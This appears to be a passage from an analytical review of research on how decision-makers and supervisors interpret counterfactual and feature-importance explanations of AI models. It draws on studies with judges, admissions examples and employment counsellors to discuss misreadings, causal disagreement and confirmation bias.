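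People who drew unsupported conclusions from the feature importance chart were more confident than people who saw its limits (p < .001). The study found no such difference for counterfactuals. Across all the explanations, participants who did well on statements the explanation settled did not do detectably better on statements it left open (p = .10). Similarly, the judges passed a comprehension test and then misread the first cases. An institution that only checks whether its staff can read an explanation's content will not learn whether they know what the explanation leaves open.

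Interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) show more of the reasoning behind these mistakes. The nine participants, who had no training in machine learning, answered questions about a model's score for Alex, who was applying for a higher credit card limit. All nine understood which changes would have raised his score to the target, but seven also thought the features in the counterfactual were the ones that mattered most to his current score. Four thought that if a feature had to increase, its current value must have been lowering the score.

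That last inference can be false. As the college example showed, an SAT score can count in an applicant's favour even though a higher one would have got her in. One interviewee also assumed that a helpful change would keep helping if Alex took it further. That assumption can also fail, as in the alien game described earlier, where extra leaves of plant 2 helped only up to five.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) argues that readers tend to overlook that a counterfactual can also fail for the same person once other facts about her change. Suppose the college applicant raises her GPA to 3.5 but retakes the SAT and gets 1190. Her overall score is then 0.796, and the college rejects her again. The 3.5 figure may not apply to other applicants at all. Someone with an SAT score of 1000 would miss the cut-off even with a perfect GPA of 4, because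 their overall score would be 0.775.

There is less evidence that people apply a counterfactual to somebody else's case. All nine interviewees were shown a different type of explanation, curves of how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varies, and assumed the curves would look the same for other applicants. They would plausibly treat counterfactuals the same way, and supervisors would plausibly be especially prone to this because they see explanations from many files and look for patterns in them. None of these studies tested supervisors.

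### Whether better wording or training would prevent the mistakes

The researchers' poor wording or insufficient training might explain these misreadings, and the judges' display supports this view to some extent. Each line used the present tense to describe how the recommendation "decreases" or "increases" if a factor "changes" from one value to another. A judge could easily mistake this for new information about the defendant. A sentence such as "If he had missed only one hearing, the tool would have recommended B" would have been harder to misread. The survey then asked for a second decision, which may have suggested to the judges that something about the case was new.

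Tešić and Hahn's note is also evidence that a few sentences can help, as is an online study of 316 people in *Explanation Navigator*. In that study, a chatbot told participants which of their conclusions the explanation couldn't support and why, then offered another explanation that did answer their question. Participants became significantly better at recognising what an explanation left open. However, the study tested the chatbot with feature importance and the single-feature curves, not with counterfactuals.

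The judges' second round is the best test of training. After the first four judges misread the explanations, Yacoby and colleagues wondered whether their instructions had caused this, because the tutorial had described what a counterfactual was but not how a judge might use one. For the other four judges, they added a live presentation with examples. A judge whose defendant had just turned 23 could look up what the tool would have recommended at 22, and a judge who thought there was a good excuse for a missed hearing could see the recommendation with that missed hearing left out. The researchers also asked the judges to explain the counterfactuals back, and nearly all did so well.

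These judges could correctly explain what a counterfactual is, but within an hour, once the cases began, they too mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. When the researchers corrected them, they largely ignored the explanations. This is strong evidence that a short briefing would not be enough.

The study is much weaker evidence about wording, because the second group of judges read the same kind of present-tense lines as the first. It also doesn't rule out that longer training might help. And because each round had only four judges, who came from different states, the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

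General education doesn't seem to substitute for specific training. In the 200-person study, people with a background in science or technology did better on questions about what an explanation settled, but weren't detectably better at recognising what it left open. Each step up in education, such as from a college diploma to a bachelor's degree, was associated with only 0.17 more correct answers out of four on what the explanation left open.

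The corrections that worked reached people while they were reading. The judges stopped mistaking the changes for real ones when a researcher told them, in the middle of a case, that the changes were hypothetical. Tešić and Hahn's participants saw a reminder of the note before they answered, and the chatbot responded to questions about the explanation on the screen. More information without a correction did not reliably help. When Xuan and colleagues showed their interviewees all three explanations of Alex's score side by side, several used the new ones to confirm what they already thought. One still treated the features in the counterfactual as the important ones after reading a feature importance explanation. The studies are too different to prove that timing was decisive, but a judge who works alone has no researcher there to correct a misreading.

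Better wording would also not address the judges' later objection. Once corrected, they understood that the changes were hypothetical but still saw no reason to consider them when deciding about a real defendant. Only one judge described a possible use for a counterfactual in court, which was to see how much the recommendation would change if the defendant had since turned his life around and an old missed hearing no longer deserved much weight.

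The same judge said that a large jump after a single change, such as from B to E, would raise both questions about the tool's underlying math and concern that the original recommendation was not restrictive enough. The second reaction treats the jump as evidence about the defendant rather than the tool, even though the change that produced the jump is not in his record.

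## Why two informed readers can reach different conclusions

Readers can disagree even after every misreading has been corrected. Suppose the admissions officer and the supervisor both learn that a rejected applicant would have got in with an SAT score of 1230. They know that this is a claim about the model, that her real score is still 1200, and that 1230 may not be enough for other applicants. The officer could conclude that the college should admit her, while the supervisor concludes that it was right to reject her.

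According to Alvarez and Ruggieri's theory of causal perception, people can draw different conclusions from the same information because they hold different beliefs about causes. The theory is a mathematical framework illustrated with examples, not an experimental finding.

### Disagreement as a distance

The framework has a sender and at least two receivers. Here the applicant is the sender, her file is the information, and the officer and the supervisor are the receivers. Each receiver has a probability distribution, a view of how likely the various combinations of grades, test scores and outcomes are. Perception, in Alvarez and Ruggieri's sense, occurs when two receivers' distributions are far enough apart:

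d(P_officer(X), P_supervisor(X)) > ε

X is the information, d measures the distance between the two distributions, and ε is a threshold that someone has to choose. Without a threshold, nearly any two people would count as perceiving the file differently.

Such differences can arise without beliefs about causes. Alvarez and Ruggieri draw on the representativeness heuristic, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical example. An officer might compare an applicant with a successful student from an earlier year, or with an imagined ideal one. A supervisor who has a different student in mind will estimate a different probability from the same file.

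Two people can also agree on every probability and still disagree about what would happen if something changed. Suppose both know that students with high grades tend to have high test scores. One thinks the study habits behind good grades raise test scores, and the other thinks preparing for the test raises grades. The college's records fit both beliefs. But only the first person expects that this applicant would have scored higher on the SAT with better grades.

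To cover "what if" questions, Alvarez and Ruggieri assign each receiver a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe which variables cause which others and how strongly. The model yields one probability distribution for the world as it is and another for each change someone might ask about. Causal perception occurs when two receivers' models yield distributions that are too far apart.

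The disagreement can take two forms. It is structural if the two people draw different causal arrows, for instance because only one of them thinks that school funding affects test scores. It is parametrical if they draw the same arrows but disagree about the size or direction of an effect. (An earlier version of the paper calls these unfaithful and inconsistent perception.)

### Thirty points and a better-funded school

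Suppose the applicant went to school in a poorly funded district. The college's formula doesn't use this fact, but both readers know it and wonder how much it held her back. Their beliefs fit a simple equation:

SAT = U + β × D

D is 1 for a well-funded district and 0 for a poorly funded one, β is the points that better funding adds, and U is everything else that affects the applicant's score, such as aptitude and practice. D is 0 for this applicant, so U must be 1200. To find what she would have scored in a well-funded district, a reader keeps U at 1200, changes D to 1 and gets 1200 + β. The reader then puts this score into the college's formula along with her GPA of 3.4.

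The officer believes better funding would have added 60 points to the applicant's SAT score. That gives her 1260 and an overall score of 0.8125, so the college would have admitted her. The supervisor believes it would have added only 10, which gives 1210 and 0.794, so the college would have rejected her anyway. Their disagreement is parametrical, since both accept that funding affects test scores but differ on how much.

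Both readers learn from the explanation that she was 30 points short. The officer thinks a better school would have added 60 points and the supervisor thinks 10, so only the officer concludes that a better school would have got her in. If the supervisor had estimated 40 points, they would still have disagreed about how much a better school helps, but they would have agreed that it would have got her in. The explanation leads them to opposite conclusions only if the gap lies between their estimates.

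The readers' disagreement in the same example can be measured as a distance. Suppose each reader's uncertainty about the effect follows a normal distribution centered on their estimate, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The officer then thinks there is an 84% chance that a better-funded district would have added at least 30 points, and the supervisor thinks there is a 25% chance. The usual distance for a question with two possible answers is the difference between the probabilities, which is 0.59 here. The distance is zero for the question of what actually happened, because both readers know that the college rejected her.

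The disagreement becomes structural if the supervisor removes the arrow from funding to test scores. The table shows this case and a less obvious one.

| Belief about a better-funded district | SAT | GPA | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer: adds 60 SAT points | 1260 | 3.4 | 0.8125 | Admit |
| Supervisor: adds 10 SAT points | 1210 | 3.4 | 0.794 | Reject |
| Supervisor: no effect on the SAT | 1200 | 3.4 | 0.790 | Reject |
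| Supervisor: affects the SAT only through grades | 1220 | 3.5 | 0.8075 | Admit |

In the last row, the supervisor thinks a better school would have raised her GPA by a tenth of a point and the extra studying would have added 20 SAT points. The supervisor's model still has no direct arrow from funding to the SAT, but the supervisor now agrees with the officer that a better school would have got her in. The second officer in Alvarez and Ruggieri's own structural example has a similar model, where an applicant's address affects grades and grades affect test scores. A missing arrow therefore doesn't show that two people will reach different conclusions, because the effect may be indirect.

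A structural disagreement can be smaller than a parametrical one. In an equation like the one above, removing the arrow is the same as setting β to zero, so a supervisor who believes there is no effect is closer than the officer to a supervisor who believes the effect is 10 points. Reversing an arrow is different, because changing the strength of an effect cannot turn "grades raise test scores" into "test scores raise grades".

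The officer and the supervisor can't settle their dispute by running the model, because it has no input for school funding. They need evidence about schools, and even with good data they may still disagree. Alvarez and Ruggieri cite work by Binkyte and colleagues, who found that different algorithms for inferring causes produced different causal graphs from the same dataset. The choice of graph could change whether a system was judged fair.

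Alvarez and Ruggieri call the bias in such cases subjective, meaning that each receiver is biased relative to the other. One receiver is biased in a stronger sense only if people agree to treat the other as the standard, for example because the other represents a fair decision-maker. A cognitive bias is measured against the evidence, so the supervisor's authority to overrule the officer doesn't affect who is right about schools. If the true effect of better funding were 40 points, the officer and the supervisor would both be wrong about the size of the effect, but the officer would be right that a better school would have got the applicant in (1240, for a score of 0.805).

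Even if the supervisor and the officer agree on the causal question, they might still disagree about what is fair. The supervisor could accept the officer's 60 points and still believe that the college should judge all applicants on the scores they actually achieved.

### How each reader builds a causal model

Alvarez and Ruggieri describe two steps that turn a person's experience into a causal model. In the first, categorisation, the person attaches associations to each piece of information. In their example, one admissions officer associates the SAT with tutoring, expense and performance on the day; GPA with discipline, school funding and potential; and a home address with family income and the school district. A second officer has the same associations for GPA and address but none for the SAT.

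The second step, signification, turns these associations into causal claims. The first officer reasons that family income pays for tutoring and tutoring raises test scores, so she or he draws an arrow from address to SAT. The second officer has no associations with the SAT to connect to income, so she or he doesn't draw this arrow. A structural disagreement can therefore begin with something one person never thought of.

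To represent parametrical disagreement, signification gives each link between associations a weight and adds up the weights. In another of the paper's examples, two admissions officers both think that family income affects SAT scores. One thinks of private tutoring, which only some families can afford. The other thinks of online resources, which most applicants can use, and so gives income less weight. The first officer is less impressed by a high score from a wealthy applicant than by the same score from a poor one, while the second treats the two scores much alike.

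The officer's 60 points could likewise be a sum, perhaps 40 for test preparation courses and 20 for experienced teachers. The supervisor may think applicants in every district prepare online, which leaves only 10. Breaking down the totals would show both that they disagree mainly about how students prepare for the test.

Adding up weights works only if each cause contributes a fixed amount whatever the others do. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume this by using linear equations, and they admit that the assumption is restrictive. For example, a weighted sum can't represent an officer's ordinary belief that tutoring helps only students who also practise at home.

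They also suggest that some facts divide readers more than others. They call attributes such as gender and race "loaded", because people readily add stereotypes to them. A form may record only that an applicant is female, but a reader may also expect behaviour they think of as feminine. The theory therefore predicts that a counterfactual explanation that mentions race or a home address will produce more disagreement than one that mentions only a test score, but this needs testing.

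The question about schools may also not occur to every reader. Alvarez and Ruggieri borrow from norm theory, in which Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed that people respond to an event by imagining alternatives based on what they regard as normal. An officer who regards a well-funded school as normal is likely to ask how the applicant would have done at one. A supervisor from a poorly funded district may not see the applicant's school as unusual, and may instead wonder why the applicant didn't retake the test.

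### The officer and supervisor in the original paper

Alvarez and Ruggieri have their own example with an officer and a supervisor, but its current version uses feature importance rather than a counterfactual explanation. The officer and the supervisor receive the same explanation of the college's score but can interpret it differently because they have different causal models.

An earlier version of the paper refers to factual and counterfactual explanations but describes only an officer, who is unsure about the model's scores for a group of applicants. The officer asks for explanations and then decides whether to use or ignore the scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri ask how anyone could ensure that people interpret such explanations as intended, or allow for several interpretations when several people have an equal say. Both versions are thought experiments, so they show that opposite readings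 are possible but not how often they happen.

Informed readers can disagree over both types of explanation, though the disagreement takes a different form. In the college example, the feature importance explanation attributes −0.0375 of the applicant's score to her SAT, which is 100 points below average. The officer would attribute 60 of those 100 points to her school district and the supervisor would attribute 10, so they disagree about how much of the low SAT score reflects her schooling. The counterfactual explanation shows that she needed 30 more points, so the officer would conclude that her schooling accounts for the whole shortfall, while the supervisor would conclude that it does not.

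### When each reader sees a different explanation

The officer and the supervisor can reach different conclusions even if they have the same beliefs about causes. Suppose both think that a better-funded district would have raised the applicant's SAT score by 60 points but not her grades. The officer sees the explanation that a higher SAT score would have sufficed, and concludes that a better school would have got her admitted. The supervisor sees only the explanation that a GPA of 3.5 would have sufficed, and concludes that her schooling made no difference to the decision, since a better school would not have raised her grades.

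Both explanations are correct. The supervisor wrongly treats the change on the screen as the only one that would have worked, but the screen shows no others. The two explanations may also bring different associations to mind. Someone with the first officer's associations would think of expensive tutoring when reading about the SAT, and of discipline when reading about GPA.

Even a simple formula allows many counterfactual explanations for the same decision. Smaller rises in both figures would also have got the applicant in, such as an SAT of 1220 with a GPA of 3.43. A model with dozens of inputs may allow far more combinations, and a program that searches from random starting points could show the officer one and, on a later run, show the supervisor another.

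The contrast is starker if the explanations point in opposite directions. For one defendant in the judges study, one hypothetical change led to much lighter supervision and another led to no release. A judge who saw only the first might think that he nearly qualified for lenient treatment, and a reviewer who saw only the second might think that he narrowly escaped detention. (The judges themselves saw both.)

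Giving the officer and the supervisor all the explanations would help show why they disagree. If they disagreed only because they had seen different counterfactuals, the disagreement should shrink. If they have different beliefs about schools, it could persist however many correct explanations they shared.

### Disposition and role

The theory doesn't imply that the officer will be the reader who estimates 60 points. If the two readers swapped estimates, they would also swap conclusions. Decision-makers and supervisors would differ systematically only if their jobs gave them different knowledge or led them to ask different questions.

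Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a general reason why two informed readers can reach different conclusions. They define explainability as reasoning applied to insights into a model, which a person interprets using their background knowledge and in a particular context. A reader's understanding therefore depends on the reader as well as on the content of the explanation.

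Sokol and Flach draw on a distinction between functional and structural understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. Someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament, and can apply this to other circuits. A counterfactual explanation, such as that an applicant would have been admitted with thirty more SAT points, offers functional understanding of one case because it names a change and the output that would follow. That may be enough for an admissions officer who wants to know how close the applicant came. A supervisor who has to answer for hundreds of decisions may also want to know why the college weighs tests and grades as it does, which the counterfactual doesn't explain. It is plausible that the distinction applies to these two jobs in this way,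 but Sokol and Flach's paper is conceptual and doesn't test it.

Experiments on differences between readers have mostly looked at personal traits. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople to read scenarios about automated decisions and rate six kinds of explanation. In one scenario, a bank denies a home renovation loan to Jane, a 67-year-old retiree, who wonders whether her age or her retirement was the reason. One kind of explanation listed all the causes of the decision. The counterfactual kind compared the person with a hypothetical version of themselves. A third kind compared them with people who had received the opposite decision, and a fourth with their own past. The last two described people who had received the same decision.

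Overall, people did not rate contrastive explanations, including counterfactuals, highest for preference or ease of understanding. Ratings depended on the person, the type of decision and how much mental effort the explanation took. This weakens the earlier claim that people naturally want contrastive explanations.

Ahn and colleagues suggest how prior beliefs could produce such differences. A short explanation may leave out the cause that a reader expects, but if it includes that cause, the reader may like it better than a full list, where the cause is one of many. If they are right, an officer who already thinks that the SAT decided the case would like the SAT explanation, and a supervisor who suspects that grades did would find it irrelevant. However, their participants rated explanations of decisions about people's own lives and did not decide or review anyone else's case. Also, two people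 can like an explanation to different degrees and still draw the same conclusion from it.

In a second experiment, reported in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people online to accept or reject eight loan requests. They compared decisions made without AI, with the AI's prediction alone, and with the prediction plus one of four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and feature-based explanations. They also measured need for cognition, a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. One might expect people who score high on this trait to read explanations more closely than people who score low.

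The two groups did not differ significantly in decision accuracy or reported mental effort. Both gave the most weight to the facts of the loan request, then to the explanation, and the least to information about the AI, such as its confidence. Earlier studies of nutrition advice and music recommendation had found differences between people with high and low need for cognition. Cau and Spano suggest these differences may fade as tasks become more complex.

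The equal accuracy of people who enjoy thinking and people who don't is evidence against the simple explanation that this trait, called need for cognition, makes readers diverge. But equally accurate people can still make different decisions. If two people each get six of the eight loan requests right but make their mistakes on different requests, they disagree about half of them. Researchers would have to compare decisions case by case to find out whether need for cognition makes readers diverge.

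In this experiment, people found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than the other kinds, but these explanations improved accuracy overall. When the AI was right, people who had them relied on it more and reported less mental effort. As in the stroke study, how people felt about an explanation poorly predicted how well they decided with it.

Neither of these experiments compared decision-makers with supervisors. Lee and Chew's stroke study comes a little closer, since counterfactuals helped the students far more than they helped the experienced therapists, but both groups were doing the same task and differed in expertise. A supervisor often has more experience than the decision-maker and also sees a decision that someone else has already made, so experiments on oversight have to separate the effects of these two differences.

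### Whether people reason with causal models

It is fair to doubt that anyone reads an explanation by solving equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri use Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment as an example of perception, but it makes this problem worse for the framework. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. In the first experiments, 80–90% ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". No probability distribution allows this, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The framework gives each receiver a distribution, so taken literally it can't describe most of these participants.

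A defender could reply that the participants were judging which description suited Linda best, and that their answers make sense for that question. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that no structural causal model captures exactly how a person reasons. They treat such models as a useful tool and name the framework's reliance on causality as its main limitation.

The officer and the supervisor in the admissions example can disagree without using much of the mathematics. The officer need only have a rough sense that a poor school lowers a student's score by a lot, and the supervisor that it lowers it by a little. When they read that the applicant was thirty points short, those impressions are enough for them to reach different conclusions. Many people can reason this far without anything like a complete causal model.

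A greater weakness is that the theory can explain any disagreement after the fact. If the officer wants to admit the applicant and the supervisor doesn't, some pair of β values will always fit. To test the theory, researchers would have to ask both people in each pair how much they think school funding matters before showing them the explanation, then predict from their answers which pairs will disagree. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider building models of people's beliefs from experiments or data the hardest way to apply their framework, and in their own examples they assume the models instead.

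Receivers' causal models might change after they are measured. The framework takes each receiver's causal beliefs as given and assumes the receiver uses them to interpret the explanation. But in Tešić and Hahn's experiments, explanations appeared to change people's causal beliefs, most clearly about factors that had seemed unlikely causes. If the same pattern holds across readers, an explanation that mentions the SAT would do more to persuade a supervisor who doubts that test scores matter than an officer who is already convinced, and so would bring their beliefs closer together.

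## The case that explanations strengthen what the reader already believes

Some researchers think explanations make both an officer and a supervisor surer of their original opinions, because people welcome an explanation that fits what they believe and discount one that doesn't. Tešić and Hahn's results suggest instead that shared explanations could bring the two readers' beliefs closer together.

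*How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on cognitive biases in how people use explainable AI (XAI). The review started with 285 papers and kept 37. Brand (2023), in a summary with the same title, reports that the review found 53 biases in these papers, which date from 2008 onwards.

The review groups the biases by how they relate to explanations. Some affect how developers design explanations. For instance, people treat explaining as a social exchange, so they prefer explanations they can interact with. Others distort the studies that evaluate explanations, as when participants overlook a change on the screen. Explanations make some biases worse and reduce others, for example by tempering unrealistic expectations of an algorithm. The review therefore doesn't support a blanket claim that explanations worsen bias.

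Where a paper didn't name a bias, the reviewers supplied one using existing lists and general knowledge, so the 53 biases are not 53 experimental findings. The review is better evidence of which biases researchers suspect than of how much explanations strengthen them. Three years later, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) still described experiments on how human biases interact with AI as scarce. *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?* (Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on human-computer interaction, concludes that computing systems can induce and amplify cognitive biases.

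In a later paper, *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), Bove, Laugel and colleagues sort failed explanations by cause. A failure is system-specific if the model is wrong, the explanation misdescribes the model, or several explanations contradict each other. It is user-specific if the system works properly but the explanation still fails. The format may not suit the reader, as when doctors who wanted alternative hypotheses were shown feature importance. The content may contradict what an expert knows, which Bove and colleagues call a counterintuitive explanation. Or a cognitive bias may lead the reader to misinterpret the explanation.

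In practice, it is hard to tell a counterintuitive explanation from a biased reading. One officer may reject a surprising reason because of sound experience and another because of prejudice, and the two rejections look the same until someone checks how the applicants turned out. Bove and colleagues also point out that a surprising explanation can be useful, since it may reveal a fault in the model.

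### How an explanation could strengthen a belief

An explanation draws attention to the features it names. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, argue that this takes attention away from the rest of the file, so people overrate the named features as causes. They cite psychological research in which making something more noticeable changed what people judged to be the cause. An admissions officer who reads that thirty more SAT points would have been enough may go back to the test score and only skim the recommendation letter. This strengthens the belief of an officer who already thought that tests mattered, and would create that belief in an officer who had no opinion about them.

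People may also accept the reasons that fit their beliefs and reject the others, which is a form of confirmation bias. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of two job candidates whom a model expects to perform equally well. The explanation attributes one prediction to a PhD and the other to an online course certificate. An employer who believes PhDs matter will feel surer about the first candidate and hire them, although the predictions are the same. This may be partly reasonable, because an employer with good evidence that PhDs matter should find the first explanation more convincing. It becomes a bias when the employer favors the first candidate more strongly than the evidence warrants.

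A reader may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 0.60 chance that an applicant would struggle at the college, which is odds of 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. The model's low score doubles the odds to 3, so the officer should now put the chance at 0.75. Then the officer reads that the score was low because of the SAT. This is not new evidence, because the score already reflected the SAT. But an officer who treats it as a second, independent sign will double the odds again, to 6, and put the chance at 0.86.

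Double counting by itself moves readers towards the model's answer, whatever they believed before. A supervisor who starts at 0.40 should move to 0.57, but would move to 0.73 by counting the evidence twice. If the officer and the supervisor both double counted, they would end up 0.13 apart, closer than the 0.18 they would reach by counting correctly. But if the officer likes the explanation and counts the evidence twice, while the supervisor dislikes it and ignores the model, the officer moves to 0.86 and the supervisor stays at 0.40. The gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.46. Double counting therefore drives the two readers apart only when they are also selective about which reasons they accept.

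An explanation could also prevent double counting. If the officer arrived at 0.60 by looking at the SAT score, and the explanation shows that the model relied mainly on the same score, the officer has a reason to give the model's output less weight, because it adds little new information. The officer couldn't know this from the output alone. None of the experiments below separates double counting from the other mechanisms, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

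People can also feel that they understand more than they do. Bove and colleagues cite studies in which people overestimated their own understanding, found longer explanations more plausible than shorter ones, and trusted a system more because it gave an explanation, whatever its quality. Researchers can detect this false sense of understanding by comparing how well people say they understand a model with how well they do when tested on it. Wan and colleagues expect the feeling to be strongest when an explanation matches the reader's own view of what causes what. An officer who feels that the rejection makes sense has little reason to look further, so a mistaken belief about tests goes unchecked.

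### Counsellors at a public employment service

The most direct evidence from professionals comes from a field experiment that ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at a public employment service in a European Union country. The 2022 paper by Wan and colleagues analyses the counsellors' confidence, and the 2024 paper adds an analysis of how often they were right.

When people register as unemployed, a counsellor has to assess their risk of long-term unemployment, meaning a year or more out of work against their will. The researchers trained a model to predict this from 95 features, 89 about the jobseeker and six about the job centre. The model gave each jobseeker a probability of long-term unemployment and a risk rating of low, medium or high.

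The researchers randomly chose three job centres, with 79 counsellors, to see SHAP explanations along with the probability and the rating. At three other centres, 77 counsellors saw only the probability and the rating. Comparing these groups is necessary to show that explanations amplify bias. The explanations listed the six features that had raised the risk most for a high rating, the six that had lowered it most for a low rating, and three of each for a medium rating. Counsellors then kept or replaced the rating and gave a confidence score from 1 to 5.

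The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs rather than asking about them. They used a regression that keeps only the strongest predictors of the counsellors' final ratings, which left seven features, including age, an expired contract, a social integration subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. They then counted how many of the seven were among the six SHAP features in each case. The average confidence scores below follow from their published regression.

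| Counsellors' own features among the six | Without SHAP | With SHAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

SHAP's effect on the counsellors' confidence was thus 0.28 points higher when it listed familiar reasons than when it listed none (p < .01). Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. But nearly all of the difference comes from the top row, where a list without any familiar reasons lowered confidence by a quarter of a point. Familiar reasons barely raised it. Unfamiliar reasons seem to have discouraged the counsellors more than familiar ones encouraged them.

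Wan and colleagues argue that such differences do harm even if the model is unbiased, because a counsellor with limited resources may favour the jobseeker whose rating feels more certain. This is plausible, but the 2022 paper does not compare the model's accuracy in the two kinds of case, so some of the lower confidence may have been justified.

The evidence that explanations strengthen beliefs is better for counsellors who raised the model's rating. In a second regression, raising it was associated with features such as having left school after ninth grade or not being an EU citizen. When the screen listed at least two of these features, their confidence averaged 3.79 with SHAP and 3.61 without it. When it listed none, SHAP lowered their confidence by 0.09. Explanations that fitted these counsellors' apparent beliefs, including one about nationality, therefore made them surer of overruling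 the model. The pattern was weaker among counsellors who lowered the rating, and it was not statistically detectable when the researchers used the exact number of matching features.

However, the inferred beliefs may not be the counsellors' own. The counsellors gave their final ratings after seeing the model's, so the seven features partly reflect the model. In the 2024 paper, a similar regression on the model's ratings picks out nine features, five of which are also on the counsellors' list. The explanations that "matched the counsellors' beliefs" may therefore partly have been those that listed the model's usual reasons.

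### When the model counts a degree against a jobseeker

To find a feature on which the counsellors and the model disagreed, the 2024 paper examines when counsellors overrode the model, using only the group without SHAP. The clearest disagreement was over college education. The model associated it with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' risk ratings, presumably because they expected a degree to help.

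The researchers then examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk, and checked in December 2021 whether the jobseekers had become long-term unemployed. Counsellors who saw SHAP were right 3.5 percentage points less often than those who didn't when a college education was not among the six SHAP features (p < .05), and 13.9 points less often when it was (p < .001 for the additional drop). To sort the cases of counsellors without SHAP, the researchers used the features that the screen would have listed.

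A further analysis separates cases where counsellors kept the high rating from cases where they overrode it. Adding up its coefficients gives the following differences between counsellors with and without SHAP.

| College education among the six features | Counsellor's decision | Accuracy (percentage points) | Confidence (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Kept the rating | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| No | Overrode it | +2.3 | +0.10 |
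| Yes | Kept the rating | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Yes | Overrode it | −19.2 | −0.06 |

The largest loss of accuracy is in the bottom row. When counsellors without SHAP overrode the model, they were about 27 percentage points more accurate in cases where a degree was one of the main reasons for its prediction than in other cases. With SHAP, this advantage shrank to 5 points. The counsellors apparently had some useful sense of which graduates would find work, and they used it less well when the screen drew attention to the degree. This suggests that the loss did not come from SHAP prompting them to act on a mistaken belief about degrees.

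Wan and colleagues' explanation is that the conflict took up attention and effort that the counsellors would otherwise have given to the rest of the file. SHAP may also have prompted them to override more graduates' ratings, including some that there was less reason to override. The paper can't rule this out because it doesn't report how often each group overrode the model. This possibility also makes the rows of the table less reliable than the overall drop of 13.9 points, since SHAP was randomly assigned to centres but the counsellors chose which ratings to override.

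The confidence scores do not fit the claim that explanations strengthen existing beliefs. Counsellors who kept a high rating for a graduate, against what counsellors generally seemed to believe, became more confident. Those who overrode the model, in line with that belief, became slightly less confident. Perhaps some counsellors concluded from the SHAP explanation that a degree really was a risk. Or perhaps those who kept the rating had never shared the general belief, which the researchers inferred for the group as a whole. Either way, this part of the experiment is evidence that a conflicting explanation can worsen decisions, but much weaker evidence that it strengthens existing beliefs.

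Both papers also make the results look more certain than they are. They analyse thousands of separate decisions, but only six job centres were randomly assigned. There are only 20 ways to choose which three centres get SHAP, so a test that reshuffled whole centres could never produce a p-value below .05. Wan and colleagues reply in the 2022 paper that a general difference between the centres wouldn't explain why the effect on confidence grew with the number of matching features. This is a fair point, since every centre handled both kinds of case, but it is less reassuring for the results on degrees. If graduates had more trouble finding work near the three centres with SHAP, especially once the pandemic began, counsellors there who lowered graduates' ratings would have been wrong more often even without SHAP.

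### Whether the result carries over to counterfactuals

The counsellors saw feature importance explanations, not counterfactual ones. Wan and colleagues group the two together because a reader can take both "the risk is high because of X" and "without X, the risk would not be high" as claims about causes. On this view, the results should also apply to counterfactual explanations.

Suppose a counsellor who thinks degrees help had read instead that the model would have rated a jobseeker as medium risk if she had not had a degree. This contradicts the counsellor's experience even more bluntly than a SHAP list, where the degree is one of six features. It also leaves fewer other features to look at. If conflict does harm by monopolising attention, a counterfactual could do more harm than a SHAP list.

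But the counsellor might never see that sentence. The smallest change that alters the rating may involve the subsidy or the jobseeker's age, even when the degree contributed a lot. A program limited to changes jobseekers can still make would never suggest removing a degree. Counsellors might also dismiss the sentence because the jobseeker does have a degree, just as the judges dismissed hypothetical records.

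The harm from conflict is therefore likely to carry over whenever a counterfactual names the disputed feature, though this experiment does not show how often that would happen. The finding about confidence is harder to transfer because it depends on how many familiar features appear in a list of six, and a counterfactual usually names only one or two.

Counterfactuals might also change how often counsellors override the model. In the stroke study, adding them led people to reject more of the model's outputs, which helped because most of those outputs were wrong. At the employment service, overriding a high rating was 43 percentage points less accurate than keeping it when there was no SHAP explanation and a degree was not a main reason. An explanation that encouraged more of these overrides would probably have reduced accuracy.

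### Strong and weak opinions

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud, to find out what they were thinking when they read an explanation. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from a biography. Each person made 16 decisions alone, then went through the same cases with an AI model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was feature importance, shown as a bar chart or as coloured words in the biography. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the model's training data, each with the model's prediction and the right answer.

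People with a strong opinion often made little use of the explanation. One participant ignored the AI's prediction because they were sure that truck drivers earn well. When a strong opinion matched the prediction, people decided quickly and sometimes didn't check the explanation. When they didn't check it, any extra confidence must have come from the prediction, not the explanation.

People who said their intuition was weak read the explanations more closely. If they found nothing wrong, or couldn't make sense of what they saw, they tended to follow the AI. Some changed their minds about which features mattered. This suggests that explanations most influence people who have little existing belief to strengthen. That fits Tešić and Hahn's results better than it fits the idea that explanations entrench opinions.

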